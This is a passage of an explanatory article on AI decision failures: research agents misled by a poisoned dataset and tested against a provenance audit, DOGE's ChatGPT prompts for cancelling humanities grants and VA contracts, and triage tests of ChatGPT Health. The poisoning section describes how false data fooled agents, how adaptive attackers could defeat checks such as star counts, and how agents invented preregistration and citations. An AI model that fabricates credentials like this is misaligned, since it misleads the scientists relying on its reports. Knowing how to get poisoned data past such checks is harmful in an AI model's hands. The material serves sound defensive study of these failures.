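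Agents flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs. They attributed it to a mistake in method or reporting in 23 of these and recognised deliberate tampering in only four. On the European data, for example, some agents saw that the documentation made baseless causal claims, but they treated this as the familiar error of confusing correlation with causation and did not ask why somebody had made the claims.

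Asking for a critical analysis made the conclusions more accurate without making the agents much better at spotting the tampering. They flagged a problem in 3.3% of runs with the minimal prompt, 8.7% with the targeted one and 6.0% with the critical one, differences that could be due to chance. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of the critical prompt's benefit to agents not retrieving the false dataset at all. Their figures suggest a smaller role for retrieval, which fell from 90.7% to 76.7%. If the agents had then used the data as readily as they did with the minimal prompt, false conclusions would have fallen by only

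$$(0.907 - 0.767) \times \frac{0.613}{0.907} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5 percentage points, and the actual fall was 34.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came after the download. Agents often dropped the data because it seemed unsuitable for the analysis that the prompt requested, and sometimes because it had not been through peer review. An attacker who supplied data better suited to causal analysis might lose less ground.

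The attack fully succeeded in 62.0% of runs with Gemini, 55.3% with Claude and 31.3% with Codex. Codex flagged problems most often, in 11.3% of runs, compared with 4.7% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. These differences in flagging, of seven to nine points, are too small to explain why the attack succeeded so much less often on Codex.

Full success ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for generative AI and motivation. The researchers point out that the car prompts included an instruction to question how accidents are reported, while the effect of AI on motivation is a new question with disputed findings. The prompts and the hosting site changed along with the topic, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the subject itself. All five subjects are social questions on which experts disagree. In chemistry or medicine, agents may have firmer knowledge for rejecting a false dataset,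 but errors can also take more expertise to spot.

### Invented credentials

In some runs, the agents made the false data look more trustworthy than the attacker had. One agent falsely stated that the false dataset was preregistered, meaning that its creators had published their plan before collecting the data. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the false dataset, when the paper cited only the genuine one. Agents also explained surprising results by combining real literature with the attacker's documentation, which made it hard to trace the source of the false claim.

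A scientist who reads such a report would see two normal signs of quality and might not check either. The attacker poisoned the dataset but never claimed that it was preregistered. The agent hallucinated that claim, adding to the error the poisoning caused.

The false dataset on AI and motivation also led some agents to question the validity of the genuine one. The false dataset's documentation criticised the original study's methods and described improvements that nobody had made. Conflicting datasets would normally make a researcher suspicious, but here the attacker had already supplied a reason to trust the wrong one. Gyevnár and colleagues give examples of both behaviours but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

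People also invent origins for data. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, whose authenticity nobody could verify. Retraction Watch reported in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) that some papers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, while others attributed it to clinical volunteers or the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts contradict each other, so most must be false. There is no evidence that anyone created the datasets to mislead. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where data comes from, and that synthetic datasets on the site are meant for testing methods, not for medical decisions.

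### The provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues tried two defences that a scientist could add to an agent's instructions. The "scientist persona" described an intellectually honest, rigorous and critical researcher. The provenance audit kept this persona and added five checks:

- **Citing papers:** whether at least one credible scientific publication cites or uses the dataset.
- **Social markers:** how many stars, downloads or citations the dataset has.
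- **Statistical anomalies:** whether simple measures such as the range, mean and median look wrong.
- **Related datasets:** whether its scale, distributions and structure match those of other data on the topic.
- **Poisoning caution:** whether somebody may have manipulated the data on purpose.

The agent scored each check and combined the scores into an overall risk rating. The researchers tested both defences with the minimal prompt, which had been the most vulnerable. They also repeated the undefended runs in case the models had changed, and ran each condition 150 times.

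| Instructions | Full or partial success | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt only | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and provenance audit | 8.7% | 77.3% |

Full success fell to 0% with the audit, compared with 16.7% for the persona alone. But in 13 of the 150 audited runs, false data still reached the statistics or conclusions, with a caveat or a partial warning. A policy adviser who copied a number from one of those reports without the caveat would spread the false finding.

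The two defences worked at different stages. With the persona, agents often analysed the false data but left the result out of their conclusions. With the audit, they used the false data in only 40% of runs. They also identified deliberate manipulation as the cause in 58.7% of runs with the audit, compared with 14.0% with the persona.

If a warning from any one of the three agents had counted as a detection, the detection rate would have risen by 18.7 percentage points with the audit, to 96%, and by 41.3 points with the persona, to 72%. The agents agreed on which runs to flag only slightly more often than chance, and each had different weak topics. For example, Claude did poorly on hiring, where Codex did best. The researchers did not report how many more honest datasets would be rejected if one warning were enough.

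Comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, with an odds ratio of about 648. The odds ratios were 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for citing papers and 30 for social markers. An odds ratio of 30 means a one-step change in that check's score multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by 30. The explicit caution about poisoning was a weaker predictor, but the researchers suspect it prompted agents to consider manipulation at all.

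Because each agent built its rating from the same five scores, these odds ratios describe how the agents reached their verdicts, not how many false datasets each check would catch by itself. The researchers did not test the checks separately or try the audit without the persona, so a laboratory that kept only the comparison with related data could not count on the same protection.

### An attacker who knows the checks

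Gyevnár and colleagues did not test an attacker who had read the audit and altered the data to pass it. They acknowledge that stronger defences might be needed against more advanced attackers. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a different experiment on research agents and found that an attacker who adapted could bypass the team's own provenance-based defence.

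Social markers, such as the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like, are probably the easiest check to defeat. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched more than five years of activity on the site for accounts that behaved like paid promoters. It identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with campaigns to collect them. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware. A high star count is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is genuine, and a dataset may have few stars only because it is new.

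The citation check can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat it. Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from the two Kaggle datasets, and 86 review articles that cited those models. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. An agent looking for one credible publication would have found many, although the datasets met none of the nine provenance criteria the researchers applied. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral student. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that researchers who had used the stroke data in another paper still justified doing so that month because it was "widely adopted".

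Simple statistics catch careless changes more easily than careful ones. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible and lack the anomalies that automatic checks detect. Comparison with related data is harder to defeat because the attacker does not control the other datasets. But it requires a genuine dataset on the same question, which was always available in this experiment. If the false dataset covered a new disease or years without published official figures, an agent would have less to compare it with.

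### The cost in honest data

The researchers partly measured how often the audit rejected genuine data. It advised against using a dataset they had not altered in three cases, which they report as a false positive rate of 2.0%. The data in all three cases contained real statistical anomalies, so the advice may have been reasonable.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, most of the audit's warnings could be wrong if tampering is rare. Suppose one dataset in 1,000 is false, and the audit flags 77% of false datasets and 2% of honest ones. It would then raise about 20 false alarms per 1,000 datasets, and only about one warning in 27 would be correct. That would be tolerable if a warning led a person to look at the data, but wasteful if the agent silently discarded the data. The actual rate for honest data could be higher or lower, because no run in the experiment tested the audit with only honest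 data available.

A stricter rule that rejected anything of unproven origin would discard far more valid data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in papers written by AI agents, with no attacker involved. Only 21 of 135 papers had passed an integrity check by a language model. The researchers built a program to trace numbers in the papers back to the experiments that produced them. In two samples of numbers the program could not verify, human reviewers found a valid source for 57% and 72%. The researchers therefore recommend sending unverified numbers to a person instead of treating them as false.

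Their program would be little help against a falsified dataset. It checks whether an agent's numbers came from the stated analysis, so an agent that correctly analysed false data would pass.

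## Prompts used to cancel US grants and contracts

Even when nobody has tampered with a language model or its data, it can lead people to a wrong decision if they ask it the wrong question or give it too little to read. In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created to cut federal spending, used language models to pick out humanities grants and veterans' health contracts for cancellation. The wording of both prompts is public. The evidence comes from court records, leaked code and interviews rather than controlled experiments, so it shows what the models answered but not what a better prompt would have changed.

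### The question put to ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museum exhibits and public programmes. In January 2025, the president ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. In response, NEH staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or "not applicable".

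McMahon (2026), the federal judge who later ruled on the cancellations, describes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* how two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over this review in March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation.

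The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued, has published a list of the court exhibits. According to ACLS (2026), Fox used the prompt on 1,162 grants and told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. DEI can mean an organisation's policies for recruiting people and treating them fairly. More loosely, it can mean any work about a minority group, or even anything that welcomes the public. ChatGPT's answers shifted between these meanings. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence after the Civil War, because the event affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted its new pavilion to be "inclusive".

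The words "at all" set a very low threshold. Most work in the humanities is about people and their cultures, so a determined reader can nearly always find some connection to DEI. The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitise radio broadcasts of its Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, and ChatGPT answered yes on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered yes for a museum that wanted to replace its air-conditioning, an example the press often repeated. Any link between that project and diversity is indirect. For example, better air could preserve a collection that a wider public might then visit. If Fox had asked whether DEI was a project's main purpose, the answer for both grants should have been no.

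A forced yes or no hides differences of degree. NEH staff had separated strong connections from weak ones, but ChatGPT gave the same answer for a passing mention as for a central theme. The model also had no option for descriptions that were too short to judge. Because a language model writes its text in order, it can use an explanation that follows the verdict only to justify that verdict. If Fox had asked for the reasons first, they could have influenced the answer.

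The limit of 120 characters leaves room for about 20 words, too few for a reader to tell whether a yes was carefully considered. ChatGPT sometimes exceeded the limit. Its answer about a grant for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes was nearly 180 characters long. The answer included the phrase "this description" and ended with "#DEI", without any stated connection to diversity, equity or inclusion.

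The model did not receive much of the relevant material, although NEH held the full applications and its staff's review material. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not look at any applications or project websites. The prompt also left out the law that founded NEH, in which Congress told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. It did not include an instruction to avoid sorting grants by race, religion or sex, or mention the harm a wrong "yes" would cause.

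Two grants for veterans show how much one detail could matter. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans, serving soldiers and people in West Texas would discuss literature about war. The projects differed in other ways too, but ChatGPT's explanation for the yes was that the first project recognised the contributions of Chinese American veterans.

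McMahon suggests that another reason for the many positive answers may be that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted grounds for cancellation. That is possible, but the opinion cites no test of it. The question itself does not favour either answer, and the low threshold could have produced most of the positive answers even if ChatGPT made no such inference.

### Flagged grants and cancelled grants

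By McMahon's count, officials identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and cancelled them for that reason. If all of these were among the 1,162 that Fox had put to ChatGPT, the share flagged was

$$\frac{1{,}057}{1{,}162} \approx 91\%$$

The share that ChatGPT selected may have been somewhat lower. McMahon cites a list of terminated grants for the count of 1,057. That count may include grants that ChatGPT did not select, because Fox also marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged as a risk, according to ACLS.

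Press accounts sometimes confuse this figure with the share of grants that DOGE cancelled, which was higher. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from President Biden's term survived, a cancellation rate of about 97%.

The difference means that roughly 420 grants were on the lists without a DEI label. Cavanaugh confirmed under oath that nothing related to DEI could stay on the list of grants to keep, so a yes was enough to cancel a grant, but a no was not enough to save it. On 1 April, Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, asked Fox to spare any project whose own rationale showed no DEI component, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald testified that the aim had been to start with "a clean slate". A clear definition of DEI would probably have changed many labels, but it might have saved few grants.

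Whether this was a misaligned prompt depends on whose intentions count. By law, the NEH's chairman has the power to award its grants. McDonald did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT, thought AI unsuitable for the task, and disagreed with several of the labels when lawyers showed them to him. The prompt led to decisions he did not intend.

Lawyers asked Fox about the Colfax documentary and a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. He agreed with ChatGPT both times, so at least on these grants, its output was what he wanted. He explained that the Colfax film was "focused on a singular race". When the lawyers asked how he decided what counted as a minority, he replied, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender".

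### The court ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the scholarly societies, authors and researchers who had sued. The judge found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials had punished grant holders for views the officials associated with DEI and for perceived ties to the Biden administration. The judge found that the cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had chosen which grants to cancel based on race, religion, sex and other protected traits. The judge also found that Congress had never given DOGE authority to cancel NEH grants.

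None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having been wrong. McMahon lists labels that make no sense, such as the one for an edition of ancient Roman laws, but holds that a label's accuracy did not matter once officials had acted on it. A more accurate model would have been better at finding projects about minority communities, but this would not have made the process lawful, because Congress had told NEH to support such projects.

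The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight relevant context in the descriptions and inform the rationale, and Fox called the answers an intermediate step. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox had copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets that led to the final list. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared after disagreeing with a DEI rationale.

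McMahon concluded that when officials adopt a model's classifications in an official act, those classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The judge compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. Because Fox had adopted the answers wholesale, the judge did not have to decide how the same reasoning would apply to officials who checked every answer and rejected some.

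The government also had arguments that did not depend on ChatGPT:

- **The wrong court:** it said that disputes over terminated grants are contract cases, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon replied that the claims rested on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's authority.
- **The chairman's decision:** it said that McDonald had made the final choice. But McDonald had written to Fox that "it's your decision", and DOGE staff had drafted and sent the termination letters in his name.
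- **Freedom to set priorities:** it said that the government need not pay for every kind of speech, and that an elected administration may change what it funds. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but not that it may withdraw existing ones because of the views they express.
- **Merit and waste:** it said that the cancellations rewarded merit and reduced waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

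McMahon ordered the defendants to rescind the cancellations and barred them from giving the money to anyone else, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government appealed to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. After the appeal, ACLS (2026) told grant holders that the government still had to comply with the ruling and urged them to file their reinstatement papers by 13 July. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

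### The veterans' contracts tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and relies on private companies for many services. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code of a tool that DOGE used to find VA contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an experienced software engineer who had never worked in health care or government, wrote the tool. He started on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had tens of thousands. The tool labelled more than 2,000 of them "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them.

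An OpenAI model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and then judged whether the contract was munchable. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica notes that OpenAI models can accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

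This limit helps explain a contrast with the humanities grants. Lavingia also told his model to flag contracts related to DEI without defining the term, but it flagged very few for that reason, probably because the opening pages of a contract rarely mention such things. The same undefined term caught most of the grants, so its effect depended heavily on the rest of the prompt and the text supplied with it.

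The most important criterion was whether a contract directly supported patient care, and nearly every justification used some form of that phrase. The model flagged several internet service contracts, calling one "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That was a reasonable answer to the question it was given, because an internet connection doesn't treat patients, but a modern hospital can't work without one. It would have been more useful to ask whether patients would suffer if the contract ended.

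Lavingia could not count on the model to infer the requirement "keep a support service if care depends on it." Models seldom inferred conditional requirements like this one in the tests by Yang, Shi and colleagues.

The rule spared only contracts with a proven link to care, so a contract could be marked for cancellation because the model had failed to read the document. In one case, the model recorded every field as "not found" and still labelled the contract munchable because it found no evidence of essential medical procedures. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

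Other parts of the prompt required judgements that the model had no means of making. It had to decide whether prices were reasonable without data on what the government normally pays. It also had to decide which jobs VA staff could do, and it flagged more than 500 contracts because it classified the work as easy to bring in-house. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how governments use AI, told ProPublica that such decisions require a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff.

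DOGE's revisions to the prompt made false alarms more likely. Lavingia recalled that one section probably came from a session where a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification made in response to past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Each correction may have been sensible, but correcting only missed cancellations tends to produce a tool that flags too much.

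The tool also got contract values wrong. It reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes picked up an irrelevant number from the page and sometimes had an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were already in public databases, so Lavingia didn't need to ask a language model for them. Counting how often each value appeared would have revealed the problem, since more than a thousand different contracts are unlikely to have the same value.

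### What human review changed

Lavingia admitted that the tool had made mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He said that he had passed his list to VA employees, that staff later corrected the contract values, and that nobody had cancelled a contract without human review.

VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the project as a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He added that the department would have a contingency plan before it cancelled any service to veterans or any work it could not do itself.

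Most of the flagged contracts appear to have survived as of June 2025. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. Even if all of them were on Lavingia's list of more than 2,000, they would make up less than 30% of it. ProPublica could confirm the cancellation of only about two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. More cancellations may have followed, and the VA may have had its own reasons for cancelling those two dozen.

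It is unclear how careful the review was. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. A reviewer under those conditions could miss the same facts as the model. Still, VA staff apparently had some power to reject the tool's suggestions, whereas at NEH, DOGE overruled the acting chairman when he objected to specific cancellations.

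### Which failures a better prompt could fix

To find the cause of a bad answer, an investigator could give a careful expert the same prompt and text the model received. If the expert disagrees with the model, the model made an ordinary error. If the expert agrees with the model but changes their answer after reading the full document, the model lacked information. If only a rewritten question changes the expert's answer, the original question was wrong. If two experts agree on the facts but not on whether to cancel the grant or contract, they disagree about policy.

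| Cause | Example from the grants | Example from the contracts | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to the wrong question | The whaling museum's "inclusive" pavilion relates in some way to DEI | Internet service is not direct patient care | Define the terms and ask about the main purpose, or about the effect of cancelling |
| Missing information | ChatGPT received short descriptions instead of applications | The model found no details of the ceiling-lift contract | Supply the full document and allow "cannot tell" as an answer |
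| Ordinary model error | The history of plastics received a DEI label with no stated link | The model took an irrelevant number for the contract's value | Check answers against a reliable source |
| Policy dispute | Whether the government should fund work about minority groups | Whether the VA should hire staff instead of contractors | Leave the decision to the officials and courts responsible |

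Many cases have more than one cause. The decision on the ceiling-lift contract was wrong because the model lacked details and because the prompt treated missing evidence as a reason to cancel. If the model had been given the full text with the same prompt, it might still have labelled maintenance work as something other than direct care.

Nobody can calculate an error rate for ChatGPT's answers about the grants, because without a definition of DEI there are no agreed right answers to compare them with. McMahon's examples show that some labels were absurd, but the judge chose them to illustrate that point, so they don't show how often this happened. To measure accuracy, an agency would first have to define DEI and then have people label a sample of grants by hand. The contract values are easier to check because each contract has an actual price.

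A better-worded prompt would not have settled whether the cancellations were good policy. Coglianese objected to the assumption in Lavingia's prompt that contracts are almost always wasteful, and pointed out that some services are cheaper to buy. Lavingia accepted that outside companies might do some jobs better, particularly as the VA had a hiring freeze. A model could not decide how much risk to veterans' care a given saving would justify, even though it could estimate the cost of each option.

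However, a precise prompt can make a policy easier to examine before anyone acts on it. Fox could have asked ChatGPT to flag every project focused on an ethnic group, a culture or a gender, which is close to the criterion he later described under oath. The model would probably have answered more consistently, and anyone at NEH who read the prompt could have seen the legal problem before DOGE sent the first letter.

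## Unstated priorities in emergency triage

The prompts behind the grant and contract cancellations left key terms undefined. A prompt can also leave out which of two mistakes is worse, and in medicine that can determine whether a patient goes to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool descriptions of clear emergencies. It recommended an emergency department in only 31 of 64 responses. A later analysis of the same cases suggests that the underlying model could usually identify the patients in danger, and that much of the problem was the level of certainty required before it recommended emergency care.

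### Sixty descriptions in sixteen versions

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it two days later. They wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors independently assigned each of the 60 descriptions to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the descriptions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

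The researchers then made 16 variants of each description, for a total of 960 responses. They changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out a problem such as poor insurance, and sometimes added a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an effect.

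All 64 responses to clear emergencies concerned either an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler had not fully relieved or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The tool missed the emergency in 33 responses, 28 of them about asthma, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

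The five missed cases of ketoacidosis all included blood test results, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The tool identified the condition but treated some of the results as reassuring. It missed none of the 16 variants that gave only symptoms.

In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool had trouble when there was an "element of time", meaning it misjudged how long a patient could wait. The 51.6% miss rate comes from two worsening illnesses, so it should not be applied to emergencies in general.

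### OpenAI's reply and the answer format

The test prompt required ChatGPT Health to judge how urgently the patient should act. The tool had to give a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence score, and it had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. The prompt did not specify how much worse missing an emergency would be than sending someone to hospital needlessly. ChatGPT Health's own system prompt may have covered this, but OpenAI has not disclosed that prompt.

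OpenAI objected to the format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. The product has since changed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a release to US users in July.

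In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they gave the 60 original descriptions to six other models. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others retold the same facts as a patient might. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency descriptions, meaning they recommended less urgent care than the doctors had.

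| Wording | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text answers look worse partly because two language models converted each one into a letter. Advice to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if a ketone test is high, was converted to "within 24 to 48 hours". About 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style descriptions made the next step depend on information the model did not have.

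In an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 multiple-choice answers.

These results support OpenAI's point that a single forced answer is a poor test of a conversation. They don't show that a conversation would have been safe, because neither team let the patient reply. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team also disagreed that the asthma cases clearly required an emergency department. This doesn't prove the three doctors in the original study wrong, since they based their ratings on published guidelines, but most of the 33 misses count as misses only if those doctors rated the asthma cases correctly.

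### Two questions in separate conversations

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original cases in July. It treats a triage recommendation as combining a judgement of how likely the patient is to need emergency care with a judgement of how bad it would be to miss an emergency compared with making an unnecessary referral. Two doctors can agree that a patient has a 30% chance of needing emergency care and still give different advice.

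An answer of "see a doctor tomorrow" doesn't reveal which judgement led to it. The researchers therefore asked each model about every patient in separate conversations:

1. The first query asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, as a number between 0 and 1. It mentioned no costs and asked for no decision.
2. The second gave the same description and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.

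If the model had answered both questions in one conversation, it could have adjusted the probability to justify its decision, or the reverse.

The two sets of answers can be linked by a standard rule from decision theory. Let p be the probability of an emergency. Count an unnecessary referral as a cost of 1 and a missed emergency as a cost of r, and count correct decisions as free. Referring the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Not referring is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is rp. Referral is the better choice when

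$$1 - p < rp \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

A patient with a 30% chance of an emergency should be referred if a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, because the threshold for referral is then 1/6, or about 17%. If an unnecessary referral counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.7 for referring and 1.5 for not referring. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the patient should not be referred, because the expected harms are then 0.7 and 0.3. The advice for the same patient changes when r, the ratio of the harm of a missed emergency to that of an unnecessary referral, is about 2.3.

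The rule also works in reverse. A model that outputs yes whenever it estimates the probability of an emergency at above 10% behaves as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Yamin and colleagues estimated this ratio for each model by finding the threshold that best matched its yes-or-no decisions.

### Good rankings and different thresholds

The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning. The main analysis used 576 variants, including the 64 clear emergencies. It left out variants for which doctors had accepted either emergency care or a visit within 48 hours.

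The four models compared most closely nearly always ranked emergencies above other cases, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. One of them was GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health used at the time of the original study. The 64 emergencies were variants of only four descriptions, so they are weaker evidence than 64 separate cases would be. A wider analysis of 1,248 variants also counted borderline cases as emergencies, which added many more illnesses. AUROC was still good, at 0.88 to 0.94.

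The models ranked patients similarly well but made different decisions. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. When no priority was stated, the models from the other families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of other patients. The estimated ratios varied with the level of reasoning, so a clinic that changed the reasoning level could change its referral policy without knowing it.

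Yamin and colleagues then added a ratio to the decision query, from 1:100 to 100:1, for weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. When the prompt weighted a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

GPT-5.4 followed the ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, while the DeepSeek models did so only with reasoning switched on. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly changed its threshold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

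The wording may have helped, because the published example includes a numerical cost for each mistake, a statement that the model has "decision analysis training", and an instruction to minimise the expected cost. A hospital that only wrote "err on the side of caution" could not count on the same result.

### What priorities leave unexplained

Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce ChatGPT Health because the version in the original study is no longer available, and its safeguards and exact settings are not public. They used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in, and its decisions resembled the published ones more than any other model's did.

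A badly chosen threshold also explains only part of the failure. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, so no single trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals can account for the gap. The product may have applied different priorities to different patients, or something in its settings may have made its judgement worse.

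The models' defaults make the product's behaviour harder to explain. When Yamin and colleagues asked for a yes or no without stating a priority, the estimated ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, whereas ChatGPT Health seemed to have a high threshold for referral. The original prompt offered a tempting middle option, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the yes-or-no query did not. The ratios may also mislead, because they depend on the stated probabilities. If a model states a 20% risk for patients whose real risk is 50%, and refers them, it will look more cautious than it is.

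Most of the models were poorly calibrated, which matters if a hospital applies the 17% threshold directly. If a model estimates a 10% chance of needing emergency care for patients whose real chance is 30%, the rule will wrongly keep them away. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the hospital choose its cost ratio, have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, and use software to find the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample. For this model, the best threshold might be 6%. The method doesn't correct the probabilities, and it fails if the model ranks patients badly or if the link between its estimates and real risk changes.

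Asking the model how confident it is would not serve the same purpose. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. If the ratings were unrelated to accuracy, about 22 of those 23 would still have been high. A confidence rating also refers to the chosen level of care, so it combines the chance of an emergency with the model's priorities.

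Some differences between models are probably differences in skill. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on 150 respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of answers, and Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3%. If Grok differed only in having a higher threshold for recommending urgent care, it should have recommended overly urgent care less often than ChatGPT. It did so slightly more often, in 7.3% of answers compared with 5.3%, though that difference could be chance. Adding a ratio to the prompt for weighing the two kinds of error can't fix a model that has trouble telling sick patients from healthy ones.

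### Predicting the right outcome

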